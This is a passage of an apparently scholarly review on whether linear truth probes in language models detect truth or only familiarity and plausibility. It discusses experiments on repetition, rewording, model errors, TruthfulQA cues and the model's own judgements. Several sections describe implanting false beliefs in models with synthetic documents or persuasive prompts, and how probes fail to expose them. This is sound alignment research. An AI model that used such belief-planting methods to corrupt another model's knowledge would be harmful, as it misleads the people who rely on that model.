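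In some models, repetition also narrowed the gap between high and low truth ratings. With random sampling at its usual setting, Gemma had an offset of 0.868 and a tilt of −0.365. A statement it rated 2 when new would rise to about 3.6, while one it rated 6 would rise only to 6.1, so the gap would shrink from 4 points to about 2.5. This resembles the fluency-first model of human judgement, in which repetition makes people worse at telling true from false.

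Two features of the design make the cause uncertain. First, the model's own comments on the repeated post remained in the prompt, and a model that has approved of a post five times may rate it as true to stay consistent. Second, ratings depended on the other posts in the feed, with differences between feeds accounting for about 25% of the variation, as much as differences between the statements. The average effects are precise, but they could differ in another setting.

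### Two copies against a better source

Repetition can also change which of two answers a model chooses. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models tables about invented people, buildings and products, so the models could have no stored knowledge of them. Two tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. One came from a government agency, the source the models generally preferred, and the other from a social media user.

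When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured its answer. The repetition moved the probability of that answer by 30 percentage points on average. Attributing a single copy of the table to two different users moved it by only 6 points, even though a second independent source is better evidence than a second copy. Telling models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect but usually did not remove it.

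The result shows that repetition strongly affects which answer a model gives, but not necessarily what it registers as true. Schuster and colleagues measured the probabilities of the two answers to a question about the tables. A model could assign a higher probability to the repeated answer because it tends to reproduce text that occurs often in the prompt.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured a truth probe's score for the same statement before and after repetition in a prompt. The news feed experiment could easily add this measurement. A researcher would train the probe on ordinary statements, then apply it without retraining each time the repeated post appears. Models are good at copying earlier text, so the post should have much lower perplexity on its fifth appearance than on its first, though its wording and facts are the same. A probe that tracks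 fluency should give the post a higher score each time, whether it is true or false.

The closest evidence comes from prompts that state a false claim without deliberately repeating it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated a model's middle-layer activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. In the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the count was well above its no-fact level when the prompt contained a false fact. It stayed low in a version trained on documents that presented the same fact as true. Putting the claim in the prompt therefore did not stop the original model from registering it as false. However, the method is not a truth probe, and such words might also come up because the model is preparing to write an objection.

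### Repetition during training

Training a model on a false claim can thoroughly change its answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-known facts. The text included news stories, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other genres, and a set share of it contained a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

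| Share of training text with the wrong answer | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

When right and wrong answers were equally common in the new text, the models gave the wrong one about 30% of the time, presumably because their earlier training favoured the right one. Churina and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into a preference between the two answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for the wrong answer appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. This method measures which answer the model is about to give, which could differ from what a truth probe would detect in a complete statement.

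*Believe It or Not* used linear probes to examine Llama 3.3 70B after it was trained on 40,000 artificial documents for each false claim. The model's activations for many of these claims resembled those for genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable. Persuasive prompts could make the model use a false claim in its answers, but its activations for that claim still differed from those for facts it had learned.

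These findings resemble the human ones, in which very implausible statements remain hard to believe. But training on thousands of documents changes both what is familiar to the model and what it has learned as fact, so a probe that detects either would respond. The researchers also found that varied documents spread a claim into the model's other answers better than paraphrases of a single account did, which suggests the models learned from apparent evidence as well as repetition. Repeating a claim in a prompt is the cleaner test because it leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged.

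### Typing errors, Yoda and French

For wording, there is a large study that used probes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* covers ten models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and four sets of statements. The simplest set is Azaria and Mitchell's, and the others combine questions from TruthfulQA and two exam-style tests (OpenBookQA and MMLU) with right or wrong answers. The researchers altered the text in five ways:

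- They added typing errors at one to five random places.
- They inserted stray punctuation, at its most severe after every five characters.
- They changed the word order to imitate Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They negated the statements.
- They translated them into French and Spanish by machine.

For each altered version, the researchers trained new linear and non-linear probes on part of the altered text and tested them on the rest. They also measured P(True), the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, and plotted AUC against average perplexity. In OLMo, a model whose training text is public, versions with lower perplexity tended to contain more word sequences that occur often in that text (a correlation of −0.69), so low perplexity is a reasonable stand-in for familiar wording here.

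In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, and AUC generally fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slopes for this model.

| Statements | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

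These slopes are standardised, so both perplexity and AUC are measured in standard deviations. A slope of −0.43 means that when perplexity is one standard deviation higher, AUC is on average 0.43 standard deviations lower. If the standard deviation of AUC were 0.05, AUC would be about 0.02 lower.

The largest model had one of the steepest slopes. With the non-linear probe on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. This roughly twentyfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much more robust the smaller model's knowledge is, because *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* does not specify which results supplied the standard deviations used to scale the slopes. The standard deviations must come from a wider set of results than each line's own data points. Otherwise, the slope would equal the correlation between perplexity and AUC, which cannot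 go below −1.

On a shared scale, the slope also depends on how much the alterations raise a model's perplexity. If AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in two models, but perplexity rises by 50 in one and by 200 in the other, the first model's slope is four times as steep even though both lost the same amount of separation. A flat slope can also mean that a probe worked poorly from the start, so the researchers left the smallest Llama model, whose initial AUC was 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

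The output of the 70-billion-parameter model was much steadier than its probes, with a P(True) slope of only −0.37 on the same statements. If the slopes share a scale, the model's output still separated true from false for many altered statements that the probes could no longer separate well. In that case, the information was still in the model, but the probes failed to detect it. The probes may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers chose each probe's layer using the original wording, or because the Yoda version can change which word comes last.

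Typing errors can also make a statement harder to understand. An error in a name may prevent the model, and perhaps a person, from identifying who the sentence is about. Among MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, AUC fell about as steeply as in the full set. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but the model may have been unable to interpret the altered questions.

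### Results that familiarity does not explain

Translation lowered AUC more than expected from the other changes, but did not measurably raise perplexity. If unexpected text were the only problem, true and false statements should have remained about as easy to separate in French and Spanish as in English. The model may connect facts less reliably to their names in other languages, or machine translation may have introduced mistakes that made some truth labels wrong.

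Negation had almost no effect on perplexity or the probes' AUC, so the activations still separate true from false when a statement takes a less usual form. But this is weak evidence that the probes don't track familiarity, because the researchers trained new probes on the negated statements. Those probes could have learned that a negated statement is false when its words are strongly associated. P(True) did get worse under negation, which is harder to explain by perplexity because perplexity barely changed.

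Topics with more familiar wording were not more robust either. In Llama 3.1 8B, true and false answers to MMLU questions were at first equally easy to separate for nutrition and high school geography (AUC 0.80 for both), and the questions were similar in length. The nutrition questions had lower perplexity (11 against 15), and their word sequences were more common in the training text used for comparison. The slope for nutrition was −0.92, about twice as steep as the −0.48 for geography. Part of the difference may again come from the scale, because the same typing error tends to add fewer points of perplexity to text that starts with lower perplexity. Even so, more exposure to a subject does not guarantee a more stable signal.

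### Lost separation and a shifted score

A lower AUC means that the scores rank true statements above false ones less reliably. It doesn't show that awkward truths get lower scores, which the fluency explanation predicts for all awkward text, true or false.

The table shows how much the two outcomes differ for a probe that labels a statement true when its score is above 0, assuming the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

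| Wording | Average score, true statements | Average score, false statements | AUC | Truths labelled false | Falsehoods labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2 | −2 | 0.998 | 2% | 2% |
| Awkward, separation lost | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.61 | 42% | 42% |
| Awkward, scores shifted | −1 | −5 | 0.998 | 84% | almost none |

In the last row, the probe rejects most truths although its AUC has not changed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* could not have detected such a shift, because AUC ignores any change that is the same for all statements, and a probe retrained on awkward text moves its threshold to fit the new scores. The results show that awkward wording makes true and false statements harder to separate, but not whether it makes a statement look false.

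To find out, a researcher would train a probe on ordinary wording, keep its weights and threshold fixed, and score each statement in both its ordinary and its awkward form. Let Δ be the awkward score minus the ordinary one, averaged separately over true and false statements. Then

shift = (Δ_true + Δ_false) / 2

change in separation = Δ_true − Δ_false

In the table's middle row, the shift is 0 and the separation changes by −3.6. In the last row, the shift is −3 and the separation does not change. A fluency signal should produce a negative shift that grows with perplexity, and a positive shift when rewording makes the text more expected. Checking for the positive shift matters because a fixed probe could also give lower scores to any text unlike its training data. The model should still answer questions about the reworded statements correctly, or the lower scores might only reflect a failure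 to understand them.

Azaria and Mitchell made a measurement of this kind when they used the same probe to score a sentence with "Durant" spelled correctly and misspelled. However, this was a single true sentence, and they had no false one for comparison.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that a fixed probe's readings can reverse during a conversation. They trained a probe on general yes–no questions in Gemma 3 27B, then applied it while the model processed prewritten conversations. For each set of questions, they summed the differences between the probe's scores for the factual and non-factual answers, so a positive total meant that the factual answers scored higher overall. The total stayed positive throughout for basic science questions. For questions about the subject of the conversation,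 such as whether the model has conscious experiences, it became negative, meaning the probe scored the non-factual answers as truer overall.

This is a reversal, not a loss of separation or a shift that affects all answers equally. The conversations made certain claims familiar, but they also cast the model as a speaker who holds them. Lampinen and colleagues found a much weaker effect when the prompt contained a story clearly presented as science fiction, which suggests that the role mattered more than exposure to the words.

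## Do probes accept plausible falsehoods and reject implausible truths?

Repeating or rewording a statement changes how well a model predicts it but not whether it is true. Testing statements that are plausible but false or implausible but true separates truth from plausibility more directly. Far more evidence exists on plausible falsehoods than on implausible truths, partly because models produce plausible falsehoods whenever they make mistakes.

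### Two kinds of wrong answer

A model can answer wrongly because something it has learned points to the wrong answer (an associated error) or because it has learned nothing useful about the subject (an unassociated error). *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two prompts about birthplaces. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, so a model may say that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess a likely city, such as Portland.

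To study real errors of both kinds, they asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 questions about people in Wikidata, a public database. The questions covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again but blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name. If the model's predictions barely changed, its answer had not depended much on who the question was about.

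They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two sets of probabilities. If P is the model's original prediction, Q its prediction with the name blocked, and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that blocking the name leaves the model at 50–50. If its original prediction was 90–10, the divergence is about 0.15 (with logarithms to base 2). If its original prediction was 55–45, the divergence is only about 0.002.

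An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated if it was below. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The model's activations for associated errors were much like those for correct answers. In both groups, the last-token activations for different people had spread apart by layer 25, to an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. Activations for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5, presumably because they reflected the question's shared wording more than the person it named.

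### Which errors the detectors miss

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. They also tried two simple scores that need no access to activations. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector uses | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
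|---|---|---|
| Last-token activation | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, even though they don't measure whether a particular answer is true. They work because models answer correctly more often about famous people. For the least-viewed people, 5% of the answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed people and 29% for the most-viewed.

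An overall score can hide this weakness. Associated errors were only 16% of Llama's errors. If one probe ranked correct answers above unassociated errors 93% of the time and above associated errors 69% of the time, its AUC on the natural mix would be

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89

This looks like a good detector, but it would be weakest on the errors that users are more likely to see when they ask about famous people.

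The same difficulty appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, close to its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had originally answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused just 33% of new questions that led to them. The training should have generalised better if the activations had clearly marked associated errors as false.

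### Is it recall, or truth?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. They base this on similarities between correct answers and "associated" errors, but their method of sorting errors builds in some of that similarity. They classed errors as associated when the output depended heavily on the person's name, then found that information flows strongly from the name in these cases, as it does for correct answers. They acknowledge this, and as a separate check they corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token. This affected associated errors and correct answers similarly, though activations at the last token still depend on the attention used for sorting.

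The selection largely removes one cue, how strongly the model relies on the name. The drop in AUC from 0.93 to 0.69 suggests how much of an ordinary probe's performance comes from that cue and others that accompany it. An AUC of 0.69 is still clearly above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), while answer probability and page views do not help detect associated errors at all. Some of the remaining signal could reflect truth. But because the cut-off was an average, the model relies on the name more for associated errors than for a typical correct answer, and a probe could also use that difference.

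The probe may also have detected the signal poorly because it read the final layer. In Azaria and Mitchell's original test on Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 83% at layer 16 and 71% at the last layer.

The model may also lack the right fact, in which case no probe could recover it. The sorting relies on one answer per question, so it does not show whether the model also had the correct answer available. The result therefore shows that a recall-like signal accepts many associated errors, but not how often the probe missed better information in the model.

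Associated errors are also only one kind of plausible falsehood. The unassociated answers were the model's best guesses, so they could also be ordinary names and believable dates. The two groups differ in whether the model links the answer to a particular person. Probes that catch unassociated errors may be detecting that this link is missing, which is closer to detecting familiarity than the general plausibility of the claim.

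### False statements that fit the model's predictions

Instead of sorting a model's mistakes, researchers can write false statements that the model finds easy to predict. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, did this with Azaria and Mitchell's topics. In place of random substitutions, they used a more selective procedure:

1. For each true statement, they listed every alternative that the reference table allowed, such as every other atomic number.
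2. They measured the perplexity of each version in the model under test. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the lowest 10%, which they took as a sign that the model knew it.
3. They kept false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one. If the true version had a perplexity of 20, a false one had to be below 22.
4. They drew one of these at random, favouring those with the lowest perplexity.

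The resulting false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a detector based on perplexity would do little better than chance, or worse. The table gives the accuracy of probes on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, each tested on a topic excluded from its training data.

| Topic | Original statements | New statements, probe trained on original ones | New statements, probe trained on new ones |
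|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% |

On average, the probes lost nine points but remained far above chance. Text probability therefore does not explain most of their success, which agrees with the results for negated statements. Animals are the exception, but the new set contained only 116 sentences about them, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. The average may understate how much plausible falsehoods lower the probes' scores, because the procedure dropped facts the model seemed not to have learned, which should have made the remaining ones easier.

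Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that low perplexity is an imperfect measure of plausibility. They found that the models assigned higher probability to certain endings whatever the subject, so a false statement could have low perplexity just because it ended in a common word. "The aardvark eats grass" might have low perplexity for this reason, even if the model would not make that mistake.

They addressed this by having the models write both the true and the false statements. They asked a model each TriviaQA trivia question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Even probes trained on these answers averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy across the layers of Llama 2 7B, and adjusting the threshold did not help. Results for OPT-6.7b were similar.

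In this design, the right and wrong answers come from the same questions, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting whether the model is familiar with the subject. The results are what one would expect if probes usually rely on familiarity. But a model that answers correctly half the time may not consistently represent one answer as correct, which would leave little for any probe to detect.

More recent work also suggests that activations add little once a detector has information about a question's difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictors that used only features of the prompt, including its difficulty category. The probe predicted whether an answer would be correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these, which was within the noise. On questions about obscure subjects, it did 2.5 points worse. The activations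 were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, where they added 7.4 points over the words of the prompt. That behavior is determined within the model, while correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. These models are small, and larger ones may represent more.

### Teaching a model false facts

Researchers can control a falsehood's plausibility more directly by choosing the false fact themselves and training a model to accept it. *Believe It or Not* did this with artificial documents supporting false facts in four grades of plausibility. The researchers first applied a standard truth probe, trained on ordinary facts, to Llama 3.3 70B. Each test paired a statement giving the false answer with one giving the true answer. In every grade except the most absurd, the probe classified the false statement as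 true and the true one as false in most pairs.

They then tried to build a probe that would detect the false facts. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they had not taught it. For each fact, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that fact. They included the true documents to keep the probe from treating anything the model had learned from artificial text as false.

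| Grade | Example of a false fact | Result of the exposing probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the end of the model's original training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Missed all |
| Recent event within that data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally caught |
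| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Generally caught |

More plausible false facts were harder to tell from genuine knowledge, even for a probe trained to do so. When the researchers left the true documents out of the probe's training data, it detected more of the recent events, probably because it could then use traces of the artificial text. It still classified the events after the cut-off as genuine.

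### Was the probe right about the model?

Arguably, these probes did not fail, because training had changed what the model believed and a probe measures only the model's internal state. Much of the trained models' behaviour fits this view. They used the false facts when writing code and making rough estimates, and mostly kept to them when a second model argued against them. If a model accepts that Indonesia withdrew its application, a probe that classifies the claim as true has correctly identified what the model believes, even though the claim is false.

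Plausibility may also have made such a difference because it affected how fully the model came to believe the false facts. Facts to which the model assigned a higher probability before training were easier to teach. On most measures, this initial probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the training worked. The probes may therefore have classified the absurd facts as false because the model had never fully believed them. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

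Belief is a less natural explanation for the results with prompting. The researchers also gave models a persuasive prompt for each false fact instead of training them on documents. The standard probe again classified most of the facts as true, although these models often stopped asserting them when challenged. This suggests that the standard probe responds to something weaker than settled belief, such as what the surrounding text supports. If we say that the model believed each claim while the prompt was in front of it and stopped believing it later, then "belief" means little more than going along with the text.

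The exposing probe also picked up something close to plausibility. The researchers analysed a difference-of-means version of it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. Among the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe, some responded to conspiracy theories and other false statements, and some to hypothetical scenarios. Others responded to "normalness", meaning words for what is usual or conventional rather than surprising, and these pushed the score towards "true".

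The normalness features may have come from how the researchers taught the facts. Their artificial documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, so a lack of surprise could have helped the probe recognise genuine knowledge. They point out that a model can therefore represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. Still, a probe trained on truth labels did use a cue other than truth when that cue predicted the labels. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. However, it found that claims people believed in past eras differ from other falsehoods along a direction almost at right angles to its truth probe.

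### Probes on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a more natural test because its false answers are common human mistakes that appear often in models' training data. A probe that tracks plausibility should often score these answers higher than the correct ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes in 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions. It kept all the answers to a question together, so no probe was tested on a question used to train it.

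In all 11 models, the probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97. For four of the models, Cho and colleagues compared the probes with signals from the output. The table includes two of these signals, P(True) and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. The table also includes contrast-consistent search, which uses activations but no truth labels.

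| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Contrast-consistent search | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The output signals were near chance because a model can be confident in a misconception. On three ordinary question sets, the probes had no such advantage over the output signals. P(True), an output signal, reached 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, and a simple classifier based on the average activations for correct and incorrect answers reached 0.91 to 0.97. The probes therefore did better where truth and common belief conflict, as one would expect if the activations held information about truth that the output did not express.

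These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that probes can detect only plausibility. They seem to conflict with the near-chance results for model-written trivia answers, but the settings differ. TruthfulQA's answers are prewritten, and corrections of well-known misconceptions are common in text. A model's training data may include both the myth and its correction many times, while the model may never have learned the answer to an obscure trivia question.

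### What the labels contribute

The comparison between probes and P(True) is not quite fair, because the probes learned from hundreds of labelled answers from TruthfulQA and P(True) had no such training. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that probes on a larger version of GPT-2 were more accurate than the model's own answers. When the researchers then trained the model itself on correct question–answer pairs, its answers became 6.9% and 4.0% more accurate than the probes on two of the three datasets, and the probes kept a lead of 1.7% on the other. Part of a probe's lead over the output can therefore come from the labels and not from hidden knowledge.

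In TruthfulQA, the labels can also teach a probe to recognise how true answers are worded. According to *Judging by the Cover*, an analysis of the dataset, 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers also tend to be longer and more cautious. If a detector used only the opening negation and treated all other answers alike, its AUC would be

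0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06) / 2 ≈ 0.60

Several such cues together are much more powerful. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could choose the right answer in the original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, matched in format and length where possible. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that their earlier tests had not shown models relying much on such cues. But those tests concerned models choosing answers, and a probe trained on the labels has much more opportunity to learn the cues.

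Cho and colleagues checked for some of them. A probe that used only the length of the answer reached an AUC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths barely lowered the main probe's performance. They also wrote five paraphrases of each answer, and the probe reached 0.93 on paraphrases it had not seen. This shows that the probe had not memorised exact wordings. They conclude that it rules out the plausibility of the answer as an explanation, but a paraphrase of a myth is just as plausible as the original. A paraphrase of "No, you can swim straight after eating" is also likely to keep its denial.

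The results for GPT-2 give more reason for caution. The smallest version was released in 2019 and has only 124 million parameters, so it is unlikely to have learned the truth behind most of these misconceptions, yet its probe reached 0.80. When Cho and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA probes to three ordinary question sets, the GPT-2 probes scored 0.50 to 0.51, so they were useful only within TruthfulQA.

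Labels seem to matter less in larger models. In Mistral 7B, contrast-consistent search reached 0.85 without truth labels, compared with 0.92 with labels and 0.53 for P(True). In the smallest GPT-2, nearly all of the improvement came from the labels. The larger models' activations therefore appear to contain a strong contrast between the two kinds of answer that does not depend on training with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection implies, however, that this contrast could be one of style rather than truth.

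In the larger models, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the ordinary datasets, while probes trained on several datasets scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on datasets left out of their training. The higher scores are evidence of a more general signal in these models, but truth and plausibility mostly agree in the ordinary datasets, so a probe could do well on them by tracking either one.

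*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* comes closer to separating truth from plausibility. It compared directions in the hidden states of 12 models, based on 50 labelled questions, with the models' outputs. On three sets of ordinary knowledge questions, the direction was less accurate than the output in every model, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. On TruthfulQA, it was more accurate in 11 of the 12, by up to 41.3 points. A direction based only on the answers, without the questions, kept 96% of that accuracy.

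Cues in the wording may explain part of this result, but the answer-only direction also worked without further training on plain true and false statements, where a cue such as an opening "No" would not help. A direction that only picked out less popular claims should do badly on these statements, since the true version is usually more plausible, while one that only picked out plausible claims should do badly on the misconceptions. Success on both suggests that part of the signal is truth, or at least what informed sources treat as true.

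Two other findings limit this conclusion. The direction's advantage over the output disappeared in one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-14B, and outputs generally come to match the direction as models get larger. The activations may therefore reveal a correction before the output does, but not knowledge that stays hidden as models improve. The direction from TruthfulQA was also nearly perpendicular to those from ordinary questions, so a probe trained on ordinary facts, as is usual, may largely miss the signal that marks misconceptions as false, even when the model has it.

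### Surprising truths

A plausibility detector should also reject surprising truths, whereas a probe that is merely too lenient would accept them. If a probe accepts 60% of plausible falsehoods but only 30% of surprising truths, it ranks the falsehoods above the truths, and changing the threshold will not change that order.

No published study appears to have trained a probe on ordinary statements and tested it on surprising truths that the model demonstrably knows. The closest probe test is Marks and Tegmark's on negated statements, but a statement like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is not surprising. TruthfulQA includes corrections that many people would find surprising. Probes trained on its labels have high AUCs, which means they usually rank these corrections above the misconceptions, but this does not show how a probe trained on ordinary facts would score them.

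The evidence from real events concerns what models say. *Believe It or Not* uses false facts about newsworthy events that happened after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. These events were often surprising, so the false version, in which nothing happened, seemed more likely beforehand. Even before any training on the false facts, the model's answers often agreed with them. The model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on these events, and the results include only the answers it gave.

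This shows that a model that has not learned the relevant facts tends to choose the plausible version, which is a sensible way to guess. It does not show that a truth probe would classify the surprising version as false in a model that had learned about the event. The exposing probe was accurate on the true facts the researchers taught the smaller model, which is encouraging, but they did not report its accuracy on the surprising ones separately. Wen and colleagues' test of surprising truths also measured answers, which changed back and forth during training.

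Logical validity, like truth, can be confused with plausibility. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is believable. "All birds can swim; sparrows are birds; so sparrows can swim" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. People tend to judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examined the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as it judged whether arguments were valid and whether statements were true. In the later layers, the direction from invalid to valid ran roughly parallel to the direction from false to true.

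Parallel directions for validity and plausibility could explain why a model would call a valid argument with an absurd conclusion invalid. If validity can overlap with plausibility, truth could too. The two classes were much more distinct when the model reasoned step by step before answering, so the overlap may depend partly on how much reasoning the model has done. But the researchers labelled each activation by the model's own verdict, and validity, unlike truth, is a relation between sentences. Although the result is a reason to suspect that probes would reject surprising facts, the researchers did not test this.

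Good test cases are also hard to find. If a model can recall a surprising fact, the fact probably appeared many times in its training data, and that repetition makes it more familiar and perhaps more plausible to the model. For example, most people are surprised that Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the sun, but many lists of astronomy trivia include this fact. If a fact is rare enough to remain implausible to the model, the model may not have learned it, so a low score could reflect missing knowledge. A researcher would have to measure both how likely a fact seems from general knowledge and whether the model can recall it, then look for facts that seem unlikely but that the model still gets right.

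## Does the signal follow the facts or the model's own judgement?

A probe that scores a false statement as true may have read the model correctly, because the model may also judge the statement true. A model's judgement of an answer usually agrees with the facts, so a signal that follows the model's judgement will do well on ordinary tests, as will one that follows plausibility. Lu separated the facts from the models' judgements by collecting answers that models misjudged.

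### Four kinds of answer

Lu used 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 questions about who played a given character in a film. Each of four models answered every question eight times. For each model, Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and randomly picked one right and one wrong answer to each. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The main analysis included only pairs for which the model's probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for each answer.

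In one of Lu's examples, the model was asked "What is 14 × 14?" and answered 197. The right answer is 196, but when asked whether its answer was correct, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86. This is a wrong answer that the model endorses. The table shows how answers to the same question would fall into the four groups.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
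| Correct answer | A: "196", judged correct | B: "196", judged wrong |
| Wrong answer | C: "197", judged correct | D: "197", judged wrong |

In groups A and D, the facts and the model's judgement agree, so a high score for A and a low one for D fit either explanation. They conflict in groups B and C. A probe that follows the facts should rank the correct but rejected answers (B) above the wrong but endorsed ones (C), and a probe that follows the model's judgement should do the opposite. Lu read the activations at the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict appeared, so a probe could not just detect that the model was about to write "Yes".

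### Three contrasts between the groups

Let μ_A, μ_B, μ_C and μ_D be the average activations of the four groups. Lu compared three directions:

mixed = μ_A − μ_D

judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The judgement contrast compares endorsed answers with rejected ones, separately for correct and wrong answers, and averages the two results. The correctness contrast compares correct answers with wrong ones, separately for endorsed and rejected answers, and also averages the results. When we add the two contrasts, μ_B and μ_C cancel, leaving μ_A − μ_D, which is the mixed contrast a researcher would get from answers that the model judges correctly.

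Subtracting the correctness contrast from the judgement contrast leaves μ_C − μ_B, the difference between the two conflict groups. On the mixed direction, the average score of C minus the average score of B is therefore

(judgement + correctness) · (judgement − correctness) = |judgement|² − |correctness|²

Whenever the judgement contrast is longer than the correctness contrast, the mixed direction ranks wrong answers that the model endorses above correct answers that it rejects, on average. The same algebra applies to a probe that fails on negated statements because its polarity-dependent part is too long.

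Suppose the two contrasts are at right angles, the judgement contrast has length 3, the correctness contrast has length 1, and the four groups are centred on zero. The average scores on the mixed direction are then 5 for A, 4 for C, −4 for B and −5 for D. If nearly all the answers in a test set belonged to A and D, this direction would look like an excellent truth probe.

A researcher who trains on correctness labels alone, using all four groups, does not escape the problem. Models endorse correct answers more often than wrong ones, so the judgement contrast gets into the labels. If a model endorses a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *c* of the wrong ones, and the two effects simply add up, the difference between the average correct and the average wrong answer is

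correctness + (a − c) × judgement

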